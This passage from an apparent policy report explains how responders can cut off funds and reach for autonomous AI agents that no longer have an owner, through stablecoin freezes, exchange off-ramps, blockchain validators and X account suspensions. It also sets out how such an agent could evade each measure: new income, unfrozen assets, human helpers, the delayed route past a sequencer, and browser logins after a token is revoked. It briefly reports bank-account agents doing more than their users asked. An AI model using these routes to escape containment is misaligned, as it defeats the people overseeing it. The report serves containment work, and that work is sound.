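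The most serious limit of a freeze is that the agent can still earn new income. An agent that has lost all its savings but earns $24 a day at a new address can pay its suppliers indefinitely. It also never needs to hold more than a day or two of income in USDC, so a second freeze would catch very little. The responder then has to target the source of the income, such as the social account that brings in customers.

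All of this assumes that the suppliers accept only USDC. If the agent's host and model seller also take ether, the agent loses only the frozen tokens. A responder should check what each supplier accepts before seeking a court order.

### The five questions for a stablecoin issuer

1. Can the provider act? Circle and Tether can both freeze an address without the agent's key or its host's help. They need only the agent's addresses.

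2. Will it? Tether may act on a police request or on its own suspicion. Circle will usually want a court order, and it has complied at once when it received one. Private victims can go to court as well, since the March 2026 freezes came from a civil case.

3. How fast? The transaction takes minutes for Circle and may take several hours for Tether. Getting a court order can take weeks or months, so USDC is slower to freeze in practice unless a court treats the case as urgent. The responder shouldn't warn the agent in the meantime, for example by posting about the request.

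4. What substitute exists? Ether and other assets without an issuer are the easiest, and converting them costs little. Some stablecoins rely on crypto collateral instead of a company's reserves, and they may have nobody who can freeze them. The agent still needs money to buy any of these, so a substitute is of little use if the freeze has caught everything it owns and it has no income.

5. Who else is harmed? Freezing a wallet that only the agent uses should affect few others, apart from suppliers with unpaid bills and anyone who later sends it USDT. Shared addresses are much riskier. *CeFi vs. DeFi* points out that blocking a liquidity pool, a shared stock of tokens that people trade against, would hit all its users. Circle reserves the right to object to orders of this kind. Mistakes are also fairly common: Wu and colleagues removed 102 of Circle's 341 frozen addresses from their data,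 apparently because Circle had later unfrozen them. Some of those freezes were probably tests, but a responder should have somebody check who uses an address before asking for a freeze.

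## Closing the exchanges where crypto becomes cash

An agent that holds ether or bitcoin can spend it without any issuer's permission. But somebody usually wants to turn those coins into ordinary money eventually, and they need a service called an off-ramp to do it. Most off-ramps are exchanges, companies that hold their customers' crypto and currency and let them trade one for the other.

### Does the agent need cash at all?

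An agent that pays for its model, server and web address in crypto doesn't need a bank account. Conway sells an Automaton all three for stablecoins. If every exchange refused to deal with that agent, it would not be affected at first.

The people and companies around the agent would need to turn crypto into cash. Conway has to pay for servers and electricity, probably in dollars. People who buy an agent's token expect to be able to sell it again, and anyone who helps the agent, for example by opening an account in their own name, has rent to pay. This makes exchanges an indirect chokepoint. If they refuse coins from the agent's wallet, a supplier who has accepted those coins may struggle to sell them.

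The supplier might then sell the coins at a discount to a less careful buyer and raise the agent's price to make up the loss. If the old price is p and the discount is d, the new price is

p′ = p / (1 − d)

At a 10 percent discount, an agent that used to pay $24 a day pays $26.67, and its $6,000 lasts 225 days instead of 250. At a 30 percent discount, the money still lasts 175 days. The greater risk for the supplier is losing its own exchange account, which it may need for payments from all its other customers, and few companies would take that risk for $24 a day.

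This pressure works slowly because a supplier may sell its crypto only once a month. Also, if the supplier first collects every customer's payments in one wallet, the exchange may not connect any of the coins with the agent.

The supplier could also spend the coins without selling them. 38 North's *A Focus On "Cashing Out"* (2026), an analysis of how North Korea turns stolen crypto into money, lists deals since 2023 in which North Korean officials tried to trade weapons, fuel or gold directly for USDT. Most were offers or attempts, but in 2025 a customer in Laos paid partly in USDT for military communications equipment. If an agent's suppliers pay their own bills in stablecoins, a responder has to rely on the stablecoin's issuer instead of the exchange.

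### What an exchange can do

A compliant exchange checks a new customer's identity before letting them trade. It asks a person for an identity document, and a company for its registration papers and the names of its owners. An agent has no legal identity of its own, so it can't honestly pass this check. If money from its wallet reaches an account at such an exchange, either a person or company opened that account, or somebody used false papers to open it.

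The exchange also screens incoming crypto by comparing the sending address, and often the addresses the coins passed through earlier, with a database of labelled addresses. Companies such as Elliptic and Chainalysis maintain these databases, so a responder who persuades one of them to label an agent's wallet can alert many exchanges at once. Some exchanges also ask customers to prove that they own an outside wallet by signing a message with its private key. A person selling coins for an irrevocable agent would need the agent's help to do this, which the agent might well provide.

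An exchange can freeze ether and bitcoin as easily as stablecoins, because it holds the keys to everything its customers have deposited. 38 North describes a payment company in Singapore that kept four wallets for one corporate customer. The company took bitcoin from two of them, converted it to USDT and moved it to the other two. It then received an alert that one wallet was linked to North Korea's Lazarus Group. In response, it suspended the customer's accounts and froze all the funds. If the customer had withdrawn the USDT to a wallet of its own, the company could not have frozen it.

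Finally, police can ask an exchange for its records, which may include a customer's name, bank account and login IP addresses. These can help even if the agent never sells its crypto. Supporters who top up its wallet have often bought the crypto on an exchange and withdrawn it from there, so the exchange can identify them. A responder who has emptied an agent's wallet can use these records to find the people most likely to refill it.

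### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.46 billion in crypto, mostly forms of ether, from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. Investigators knew almost at once where the money was. According to Hacken's *Inside the Hunt for the Bybit Billion*, Elliptic labelled the first addresses within 18 minutes of Bybit confirming the attack.

Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, published running totals, which ForkLog, Digital Money Box's *Bybit* and Cryptonewz (2025) reproduced. "Gone dark" means investigators had lost the trail.

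| Date in 2025 | Still traceable | Gone dark | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| 20 March | 88.87% | 7.59% | 3.54% |
| 21 April | 68.57% | 27.59% | 3.84% |

The share that investigators had lost track of fell during March, so they seem to have picked up some of the trails again. The frozen share barely changed. Zhou said on 4 March that that week and the next would be critical because the money would start to reach exchanges and brokers, but by late April the frozen total was still only about $54 million.

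The thieves still sold the rest, even though it could be traced. Crowdfund Insider's *North Korea’s Crypto Theft Machine Shows No Signs of Slowing* reports Elliptic's estimate that they laundered more than $1 billion in the first six months, mainly through suspected Chinese over-the-counter desks, which are dealers who buy crypto privately. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of 11 countries that monitors sanctions on North Korea, states in one part of its October 2025 report that the thieves had cashed out all the money by September, but elsewhere says only that they had "likely" done so. "All" presumably excludes whatever was still frozen.

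An exchange called eXch handled a large part of the early laundering. It let people swap one cryptocurrency for another anonymously, which hid the trail, but it didn't pay out cash. An analysis in The Daily Hodl (2025), written within days of the theft, called it a "major and willing facilitator". By 4 March, about 79,655 ether, worth roughly $200 million, had become untraceable through eXch, according to Cryptonewz (2025). The thieves also used bridges between blockchains, which often run as programs without customer accounts. The *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026) by Global Ledger, which sells tracing software, estimates that 94.91 percent of the stolen money passed through bridges.

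MSMT describes a common way for North Korean thieves to turn stolen crypto into cash. They send USDT to a broker, usually in China, who has accounts at ordinary exchanges and pays the thieves in local currency. The exchange may have properly checked the broker's identity without learning whose money it was. A responder should expect the same problem if somebody sells an agent's coins on its behalf.

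Investigators have publicly identified only a small part of the route from stolen crypto to cash. DL News reports that a partner in Hong Kong helped convert over $100 million linked to Bybit, and that Russian brokers cashed out at least $60 million in stolen assets. BeInCrypto attributes the Russian sum to the Bybit theft as well. If that's right, the two routes account for about 11 percent of the theft.

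### What Bybit suggests about an agent

The Bybit thieves had a state behind them and brokers they had worked with for years. An agent probably has neither, but it also has much less to sell. Selling $1.46 billion in crypto takes a network, while a single private buyer might take $6,000 worth. The Bybit theft is good evidence that exchanges can't keep out a well-connected seller, but weaker evidence of how a beginner would do.

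A smaller theft suggests that beginners struggle to move stolen crypto. In March 2024, thieves who were probably North Korean IT workers took $62.5 million from Munchables, a blockchain game. MSMT reports that they cashed out only $6,220, through a deposit address at the exchange MEXC, and returned the stolen money the next day. Their main difficulty was getting the money off the game's blockchain, because outside bridges accepted no more than 3 ether at a time and the official bridge had a 14-day wait. The exchange's checks may have had little to do with their failure, and an agent on a better-connected blockchain wouldn't face those limits.

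Responders have more time to label an agent's wallet than a thief's. Across 255 thefts in 2025, Global Ledger found that stolen money took an average of 5.2 days to reach its first exchange or mixer (a service that pools many people's coins to hide where they came from), and the last of it arrived after 9.3 days. In about a fifth of cases, all of it had arrived before the public heard of the theft. An agent's wallet is often public from the day it launches, so a responder can have it labelled long before anyone tries to sell what it holds.

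Exchanges and tracing companies had more than a year to learn from the Bybit theft before April 2026, when thieves took about $300 million from Kelp DAO, a decentralized-finance protocol (financial software that runs on a blockchain). Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) reports that the thieves moved about $175 million into two new wallets and began sending it through services that make it harder to trace, while parts of the industry tried to block them.

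### How concentrated are the off-ramps?

Figures from 2026 suggest that criminals don't turn most of their crypto into cash through just a few exchanges, so a responder probably couldn't close off most routes by sending a few letters. The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto* reports Chainalysis' estimate that Chinese-language networks laundered $16.1 billion in 2025, about 20 percent of the $82 billion total.

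The business is large but spread out. Cryptonewz's *Chinese-Language Money Laundering Networks Processed $16.1B in Illicit Crypto* reports more than 1,799 active wallets, an average of roughly $9 million each. One broker may use many wallets, so there could be far fewer businesses. According to the same article, money flowing into these networks has grown 7,325 times faster since 2020 than money flowing into centralized exchanges. This mostly reflects how small the networks were in 2020, and doesn't mean they now handle more money than the exchanges.

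These brokers advertise in Telegram groups and rely on "guarantee" platforms, which hold a customer's money until both sides have done their part. There are presumably far fewer platforms than brokers, so police may achieve more by closing a platform than by pursuing individual brokers.

None of these figures covers a law-abiding host that converts an agent's crypto payments to cash along with its other income. Such a company has little reason to use a Telegram broker and would probably choose a well-known exchange. Closing the off-ramp therefore works best against an agent whose suppliers want to stay on good terms with their banks.

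### What happens when an exchange closes

German and Dutch authorities eventually shut eXch down. The Dutch announcement, cited by MSMT, put the seizure at €34 million, far less than the amount that became untraceable through eXch in the first two weeks after the Bybit theft.

Closing an exchange may also just move its customers to another one. In March 2025, authorities in the United States, Germany and Finland took down Garantex, a Russian exchange that was already under US sanctions. A successor, Grinex, soon took over its customers, and the US Treasury sanctioned Grinex that August. Cambodia's central bank refused to renew the licence of Huione Pay, a payment company that North Korean hackers used to cash out, but TodayOnChain reports that the company apparently still kept operating.

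North Korean hackers have changed how they cash out in much the same way. According to 38 North, in 2017 they used trusted private traders to avoid exchanges that cooperated with the police. By 2022 they were depositing money at exchanges in Eastern Europe and Asia that mostly ignored police requests, and by 2025 they relied increasingly on Chinese and other underground brokers in Southeast Asia. These brokers buy stolen crypto at a discount, so sellers who are pushed towards them make less money. A responder can count on a closure to cause some delay and expense, but shouldn't expect it to end the sales.

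### US banks' limits on AI agents

Money that leaves an exchange usually goes to a bank account, and US banks have recently become much warier of AI agents. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article published by the news site Axios on 22 October, that several large banks had found outside agents operating in their customers' accounts. Morgan Stanley has begun blocking such agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi also restrict them.

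Most of these agents had a username and password from their owner. Some appeared to do more than the customer had asked, such as phoning the bank to complain. Mills told CBS News in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that the agents weren't hacking or emptying accounts. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed report of a customer losing money.

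It's unclear how well banks can recognise agents. A banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents using a customer's login, according to Gulf News. Mills' sources said many banks can't tell whether an agent is following its user's instructions. Both may be true, since a bank could notice that software is using an account without knowing who is directing it. The numbers are still small at the brokerage Charles Schwab, whose chief executive said it blocks attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*.

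Banks have commercial reasons for these limits as well as safety reasons. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. An agent could move a customer's idle cash to an account that pays interest. Paying 3 percent to keep this money would cost the three banks $47 billion a year. Bank of America also wants to settle who is liable for a payment that an AI authorises, and thinks a person should approve money leaving an account.

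These limits close one route to cash by preventing an irrevocable agent from operating a helper's bank account by itself. The helper can still log in and make the payment, and the limits don't cover accounts at crypto exchanges, a supplier's company account, or a bank in a country with looser rules. Several banks still let approved services read account data for customers, so an agent might be able to check whether a payment has arrived. The published restrictions also don't include refusing a transfer from an exchange because an agent earned the crypto. A responder would have to request that separately, with evidence of a crime.

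### The five questions for an exchange

1. Can the provider act? An exchange can freeze any asset a customer has deposited, and can refuse coins from a labelled wallet. It can't reach coins that are still in the agent's own wallet. If the agent pays suppliers directly, the exchange can act only against the suppliers, token buyers and helpers who want cash.

2. Will it? A regulated exchange will probably act on a court order or good evidence of crime. MSMT notes that a platform's reputation for responding to the police may deter thieves from using it, which also means that they look for platforms that won't respond. Local authorities may be no more helpful. Countries in MSMT have repeatedly given China the names and bank details of brokers since 2023, and China hasn't indicated that it did anything.

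3. How fast? A tracing company can label an address within minutes, and an exchange can freeze a deposit as soon as its staff decide to. Pressure through a supplier may take weeks, because nothing happens until the supplier tries to sell the coins.

4. What substitute exists? There are other exchanges, private brokers and individual buyers, and some suppliers may simply spend the crypto. A person willing to sell coins for the agent through their own account is the cheapest substitute, and an exchange may not notice if the sums are small.

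5. Who else is harmed? Freezing a supplier's account could leave it unable to pay its staff or serve its other customers, so a responder should ask the exchange to hold only the coins that came from the agent. Anyone can receive coins from an agent without asking for them, and screening software may then flag that person's wallet too. Richard Sanders, an investigator quoted by Global Ledger, argues that compliance systems should use only labels backed by evidence, because unverified ones invite abuse. A responder who asks for a label should supply the evidence with the request and correct the label if it turns out to be wrong.

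## Stopping transactions at the blockchain itself

Exchanges and stablecoin issuers have no control over ether in the agent's own wallet, but the people who run the blockchain sometimes do. They can refuse to record the agent's transactions, so it can't spend its coins. On some networks they can also move the coins without the agent's key.

An agent that uses a language model would keep running after such a refusal until its next bill was due. Suzuki's Solana agent would stop much sooner because it has to record every step on the blockchain.

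### From wallet to final record

A transaction goes through five stages:

1. The agent's program signs the transaction with its private key, which needs nobody's help.
2. The program sends it to a node, a computer that keeps a copy of the ledger and passes transactions on. Most agents use a node-access provider, a company such as Alchemy or Infura that runs nodes for its customers.
3. Somebody chooses which transactions go into the next block and in what order. On Ethereum's main network, specialised block builders usually do this. Many secondary networks have a single operator for it, called the sequencer.
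4. Validators check the block and vote on it. They have locked up coins, known as their stake, which they can lose for misbehaving.
5. Once enough validators have agreed, the network treats the block as final. Secondary networks also copy their records to Ethereum's main network.

Algithami (2026) explains in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* that secondary networks are often the practical place for agents to transact, because frequent transactions are faster and cheaper there.

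A node-access provider can refuse a customer's account or any transaction from a particular blockchain address. This is a weak chokepoint because there are many providers, and switching to another may only require changing one line in the agent's settings. The provider's records may be more useful than its refusal because they can show the network address of the machine that runs the agent.

Refusing transactions at this stage may also fail to stop x402 payments. The supplier or an intermediary sends these to the blockchain, so the agent's own provider never handles them. A sequencer would have to look inside the transaction to find the agent's address, because the sender is the supplier or intermediary.

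### How many parties must agree

Ethereum's main network adds a block about every 12 seconds, and a different validator proposes each one. If a share q of proposers and their builders refuse the agent's transactions, the average wait in seconds is

T = 12 / (1 − q)

If 90 percent of block producers refuse the agent's transactions, the agent waits two minutes, and if 99 percent refuse, it waits 20 minutes. This is why the builders that refuse sanctioned transactions have delayed them but not kept them out. To exclude the agent permanently, validators with more than half of the stake would have to reject every block that contained its transactions, even blocks that other validators had produced correctly.

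Base is very different. Coinbase runs its sequencer, so one company can refuse an agent at once, and a US court can give that company an order. But Base's original design also includes a slower route past the sequencer:

1. The agent sends its transaction to a contract on Ethereum's main network that collects messages for Base, and pays the fee there in ether.
2. Base's rules require the sequencer to include these messages. Normally they arrive within minutes.
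3. If the sequencer holds them back for about 12 hours, everyone running Base's software adds the messages to the ledger without it.

A 12-hour delay would ruin a payment that a supplier expects within seconds, but it hardly matters to an agent buying a month of credit. The agent also needs some ether on the main network, so an agent that holds only USDC on Base would need help from a supporter.

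The table adds three other networks. Arbitrum and Polygon are both connected to Ethereum, while Sui is a separate blockchain.

| Network | Who can refuse a transaction | What it takes to keep it out for good |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | Each proposer or builder, for its own block | Validators with more than half of the stake |
| Base | The sequencer, for up to about 12 hours | A change to Base's contracts by the key-holders who can upgrade them |
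| Arbitrum | The sequencer, for about a day | A change to Arbitrum's contracts, which nine of twelve council members can make |
| Polygon | Each block producer, for its own blocks | All the block producers that the validators have elected |
| Sui | Each validator, by withholding its approval | Validators with more than a third of the stake |

### The DAO, 2016

The DAO was an investment fund written as a smart contract on Ethereum. On 17 June 2016, somebody exploited a flaw in it and drained about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. The contract's rules prevented the thief from withdrawing the ether for several weeks, which gave everyone else time to debate a response.

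Developers first asked miners, who did the validators' job at the time, to refuse any transaction that moved the money. Researchers then found that a miner had to run a transaction before finding out that it touched The DAO, and couldn't charge for one it refused. An attacker could therefore overload miners with computation-heavy transactions without paying any fees, so the developers gave up on the idea.

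They turned to a hard fork, a change of rules that splits the network if some participants don't adopt it. In an informal poll weighted by ether holdings, about 87 percent of the vote supported the change, although the voters held only a small share of all ether. On 20 July, 33 days after the theft, the fork moved the money to a contract from which investors could withdraw it. Opponents argued that a blockchain whose users can vote to rewrite balances has lost its main purpose. Some of them kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic, where the thief still had the coins.

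Hu and Fangting cite this episode to show how hard it is to stop even one contract. They seem to be right about Ethereum's main network, which didn't fork again after the far larger Bybit theft.

### Sui and the Cetus theft, 2025

Sui's validators acted much faster. On 22 May 2025, a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui. According to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*, roughly $61 million had moved to Ethereum before the validators blocked the thief's addresses, trapping the other $162 million. Digital Money Box's *Sui validators freeze majority of stolen funds in $220M Cetus hack* (2025) quotes the Sui Foundation, which supports the network, as saying many validators were "ignoring transactions on those addresses until further notice".

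The validators did this without a formal vote. They voted only on whether to take the money back, as Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) describes. Voting opened on 27 May, with votes weighted by stake and the foundation's own stake excluded. Ordinary holders had no direct vote but could move their stake to a validator they agreed with. The proposal passed a week after the theft, with 90.9 percent of the stake in favour.

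The upgrade let a new address act as the thief's two addresses, but only for two transactions specified in advance. These sent the money to a wallet that required signatures from four of its six keys. Cetus, the foundation and the auditor OtterSec each held two keys.

In *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, Jakobson compares the vote to the dispute over The DAO. Sui didn't split, but critics took the speed of the freeze as evidence that the network was centralised.

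### Arbitrum's two freezes, 2026

The clearest recent case is on Arbitrum, where a small group moved ether out of someone else's wallet. Arbitrum has a twelve-member Security Council that can upgrade its contracts in an emergency.

Some of the ether stolen in the Kelp DAO theft of 18 April 2026 ended up on Arbitrum. Arbitrum's council seized 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, late on 20 April. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reports that law enforcement had given the council information about the thief's identity.

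Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains the method. In a single operation, the council added a function to the Ethereum contract that receives messages for Arbitrum, used it to move the thief's ether to a holding address, and restored the original contract. The function could send a transaction in another address's name. Users send transactions through this same contract when the sequencer refuses them, so the council can still act against an agent that uses the delayed route to get past the sequencer.

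Most replies on Arbitrum's forum welcomed the freeze, but several asked what would stop the council from using the power in a less clear case. Robby Greenfield, who called the freeze the right decision, described the council's powers as "effectively unlimited". Another member noted that there were no published criteria for using them.

Returning the money took longer. Holders of Arbitrum's ARB token approved its release in May with 90.96 percent support, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). By then, people with unpaid US court judgments against North Korea had claimed the ether. Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, served their legal papers by posting them on the forum, with a federal court's permission. The heir in Hu and Fangting's fiction holds a court order but has "no address to serve them to", whereas the network's governing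 body did have an address. A judge later let the ether move to the company Aave LLC but kept it under the legal freeze, as yyctrader explains in *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*.

The council acted again after the theft of about $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) puts the start of the main theft at 20:05 UTC on 29 October. The council moved 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB to a holding address about four hours later, at 00:08 UTC. For comparison, fixing one software bug took about two hours, according to Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025), and fixing another took nearly three days, according to the foundation's May notice of the same title (2026).

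The council could not reach most of the stolen ether. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* reports that the attacker still held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, together worth about $2.4 billion.

### Can validators single out one user?

Polygon's block producers have used a feature of their ordinary software to block individual addresses. This is very similar to singling out one contract, which Hu and Rong say a blockchain's operators can't do without breaking the network's rules. On 29 and 30 October 2026, thieves moved stolen POL, Polygon's own coin, to five addresses. The coins came from users of the betting site Polymarket and from Binance. Both companies asked for help, and the producers added the addresses to a block list. CoinGape's *Polygon Proposes Hard Fork to Recover 70.49M Stolen POL* (2026) values the blocked coins at $6.5 million.

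The list is imperfect. CryptoPotato's *Polygon Eyes Hard Fork to Recover 70.49 Million POL* explains that a producer's software reads the list only at startup, and that the list doesn't cover every kind of transaction. The attacker tried to get past it by offering a fee of about 219,450 POL, or roughly $20,000, and reportedly offered validators cash. A single producer who accepted could have let the money out.

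The block list also can't return anything to the victims. A member of Polygon's validator support team therefore proposed a hard fork that would set the five balances to zero and credit the same amounts to the two companies. The proposal calls this an extreme measure that shouldn't become common practice.

Hu and Rong's claim is therefore wrong for Polygon, Sui and Arbitrum, whose operators needed only an address to stop transactions. It is much closer to the truth on Ethereum's main network, where a validator can refuse particular transactions but can't make other validators refuse them.

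Algithami describes final transactions as irreversible. These interventions don't contradict that, because the operators left the thefts on the record and then either moved the money again or blocked it from moving further.

### An agent that has stolen nothing

In each of these cases, somebody had stolen millions of dollars from identifiable victims, and the money was still within reach. The smallest sum was the Polymarket share of the coins blocked on Polygon, worth about $2.2 million, which is more than 350 times the example agent's $6,000. Even theft usually isn't enough to make a network intervene. Only a handful of the 255 thefts that Global Ledger studied seem to have led to an intervention.

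A network has little to gain from blocking an agent that has merely lost its owner. There is no victim to repay, and other users would learn that the network might block their transactions too. The people who would approve the block may also worry about being sued. Binance had to promise unlimited cover for the legal costs of Arbitrum's foundation, its main developer and the council members, according to Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets*. A police force is unlikely to make the same promise to get a small wallet blocked.

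The best counterargument is that refusing a transaction is easier than seizing money. Polygon's block producers refused transactions at the request of two companies, and Coinbase could do the same on Base without asking anyone. Refusals may also be more common than the public cases show, because a transaction that a sequencer quietly drops never appears on the ledger.

Ethereum's validators will almost certainly not act against such an agent, and Sui, Polygon and Arbitrum are very unlikely to. Base is the most plausible place to try, if a court has ordered Coinbase to refuse a particular address. But Coinbase may argue that the delayed route makes the order pointless, and there seems to be no public example of Coinbase refusing an agent this way. A responder should normally approach the agent's suppliers first. If the agent has stolen a large sum, the responder should contact the network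 within hours and name the addresses.

### The five questions for a network

1. Can the provider act? A node-access provider or sequencer can refuse an address but usually can't keep it out for good. Arbitrum's council can move an agent's coins, and so can Sui's validators if they agree to change the software. On Ethereum, it would take a majority of the stake.

2. Will it? A network may act for the victims of a large theft, particularly if the police support the request. For an agent that has committed no crime, the answer is almost always no.

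3. How fast? Arbitrum's council took about four hours in October and two days in April, while The DAO fork took 33 days. Public debate gives an agent time to leave, so a responder should ask for a temporary block before anyone opens a vote.

4. What substitute exists? The agent can use another node-access provider within minutes, or move its money to another network for a small fee if it does so before the block. Afterwards, it can still receive new income elsewhere. The same private key works on Ethereum, Base, Arbitrum and Polygon, so a responder should check the agent's address on all of them.

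5. Who else is harmed? Blocking one wallet affects few people besides the agent. Blocking a contract that others use can trap their money as well, and a disputed fork can leave everyone on the network with two competing versions of it.

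## Suspending its social media accounts

An agent can keep running after its wallet is frozen or blocked as long as new money arrives at another one. Many of these agents get that money from people who found them on social media, usually on X (formerly Twitter). X can close an agent's account without help from the agent's host, its model provider or anyone who holds its keys.

### What an agent uses an account for

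Hu and Rong describe agents that issue their own tokens to raise funds and build communities. People have to hear about a token before they buy it, and they often check the agent's account to make sure they are buying the right one. Truth Terminal also received its $50,000 from Marc Andreessen through social media.

The account also brings in information. An agent's program can read replies and messages and add them to its notes, so a follower's request may become its next task.

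Some agents hardly need a social media account. One that trades on a decentralized exchange, for example, may earn the same whether or not anyone follows it. To check whether an agent's income depends on its posts, a responder can compare when it posts with when its wallet receives payments. If payments tend to arrive soon after posts, suspending the account will probably reduce that income.

### Suspension and loss of the interface

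Software normally posts to X through X's API, an interface that accepts requests from programs. With each request, the program sends an access token identifying the account it is acting for. Developers register with X to use the API, and one developer's app may serve many accounts.

X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, distinguish action against an account from action against a developer. Choosing the wrong one could leave the agent posting or silence many unrelated accounts.

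| Measure | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the account's posts from search | Strangers finding the agent by searching | Posts to existing followers |
| Cancel one access token | Posts made with that token | Posts made with a new token or through the website |
| End a developer's API access | Every account that posts through that developer's app | Accounts that use another developer, and people using the website |
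| Suspend the account | All posting from it | The agent's program, its money and its accounts elsewhere |

tee_hee shows why cancelling a token may not be enough. It could already use X through a browser before it had a token, and Nous Research preferred the token partly because continued use of the browser was more likely to set off X's checks for unusual activity. A program that holds the account's password and can use a browser could go back to the website if its token stopped working.

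X forbids this kind of automation and warns that it may lead to permanent suspension. A responder who wants the agent off X should therefore ask the company to suspend the agent's account, not just withdraw its API access.

### What X controls when an enclave holds the password

X checks passwords on its own servers, much as model providers check API keys, so it can refuse a login even if the password is correct and only the enclave knows it.

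Forcing a password reset is less reliable because X would normally send a code to the linked mailbox, and an agent that controls the mailbox can read the code and choose a new password. If X demanded a phone number or an identity document, an agent would find it harder to comply without a person's help.

X could also give somebody else control of the account by linking it to a different mailbox. The new holder might use it to warn the agent's followers, but could mislead them by not announcing the change. tee_hee's attestation wouldn't show the change, because the certificate would be older. Nous Research mentions a better safeguard, in which an agent signs each post with its wallet key so that followers can ignore any post without a valid signature.

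X also has rules on who must stand behind an automated account. X's *Developer Guidelines* require the account to:

- display an "Automated" label on its profile
- state in its bio that it is a bot and who operates it
- link to an account that a person manages, for accountability and contact

An irrevocable agent may have nobody who can honestly fill the second and third roles, so on X, unlike with model companies and stablecoin issuers, the missing operator may itself be a violation. The agent's maker could still satisfy the wording by linking a personal account, even without the power to stop the agent. A complaint should cite the guidelines, because the *Automation rules* don't repeat these three requirements.

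X requires advance written approval for AI-written replies, but not for ordinary automated posts that follow its other rules. It expressly allows automated posts for entertainment, so an agent that only posts jokes on its own page could comply if it had the label and a named operator.

### ElizaOS and its founder

The best-known suspension in this field came in June 2025, when X suspended the account of Eliza Labs, a maker of agents, and the personal account of its founder, Shaw Walters. The company, founded in 2024, develops ElizaOS, the open-source framework behind Spore.fun's agents.

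Almost everything public about X's reasons comes from Eliza Labs, which sued X in a federal court in San Francisco on 27 August. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs Files Lawsuit Against Elon Musk’s X* reports that the company had done well using X's free API. According to the complaint, X then demanded $50,000 a month for an enterprise licence. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder sues Elon Musk’s X over alleged anticompetitive actions* (2025) reports the company's claim that X banned it for declining to pay.

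Eliza Labs also alleged that X was removing a competitor. It said X kept asking for technical details over the summer while the accounts were suspended, and didn't restore the accounts after Eliza Labs complied with a cease-and-desist demand. In July, xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies, released an AI companion called Ani. RTÉ's *Musk's X hit with antitrust lawsuit by software startup Eliza Labs* notes that X didn't immediately respond to a request for comment.

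Eliza Labs expected X to rely on Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from many claims over what they publish or remove. It argued that the suspension was an attempt to destroy competition, not a publishing decision. No court had to settle this. *X Gets AI Developer's Deplatforming Case Sent To Texas* (Perlman, 2025) reports that the California court transferred the case in October because Eliza Labs had agreed to a clause about where disputes would be heard. On 23 December both sides agreed to drop the case (MLex, *Eliza Labs, X agree to dismiss US antitrust suit over AI agents*, 2025). The Texas court then dismissed the claims with prejudice, which prevents Eliza Labs from bringing them again (MLex, *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court*, 2025).

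X restored both accounts at about the same time, after roughly six months. The timing suggests a settlement. The accounts stayed suspended until then despite the lawsuit, so a responder can expect a suspension to hold while the parties litigate.

It's harder to tell how much damage the suspension did. Eliza Labs said it hurt customer relationships and limited the company's growth. MEXC's *ElizaOS Token Surges Over 150% as X Restores Banned Accounts*, an article on a crypto exchange's website, reports that the token jumped to $0.0064 when the accounts returned, but was still 83 percent below its November peak of $0.039. That peak came about five months into the ban, while the token was replacing an older one, so the price is poor evidence of what the account was worth.

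The company's later trouble came from a class action that the firm Burwick Law filed in April 2026 for investors who held the token. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) reports that Walters settled it with the project's remaining funds and said he wouldn't launch another token linked to Eliza. The suspension didn't affect copies of the framework that other people had already downloaded. Eliza Labs had also accused X of removing AI agents from the platform, but the news reports identify only the two accounts, so it's unclear what happened to those agents.

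### X's measures against automated accounts in 2026

On 15 January 2026, X cut off API access for "InfoFi" apps, which paid people in crypto tokens to post. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said these apps had caused a "tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam", according to The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026). X left the posters' accounts alone and expected the bots to stop once nobody was paying them.

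The effect on the companies was immediate. Shahid (2026), in *X API Ban Kills Kaito and InfoFi Crypto Projects*, reports that Kaito, one of the largest, decided to close its rewards programme, Yaps, and that Cookie ended a similar programme, Snaps. Coinspeaker's *X Bans InfoFi Apps as Kaito Sunsets Yaps, Pivots to Creator Platform* reports that Kaito's token fell about 15 percent. Kaito stayed in business by moving to a marketing service that also covers YouTube and TikTok.

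Since 23 February, X has allowed a program using the API to reply to a post only if the post's author has mentioned or quoted the program's account. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Bier called the plan "Operation Kill the bots" and that replies typed by a person are unaffected. An agent can still post on its own page and answer people who mention it, but it can't use the API to find new customers by replying to strangers, though a human helper can still do that for it.

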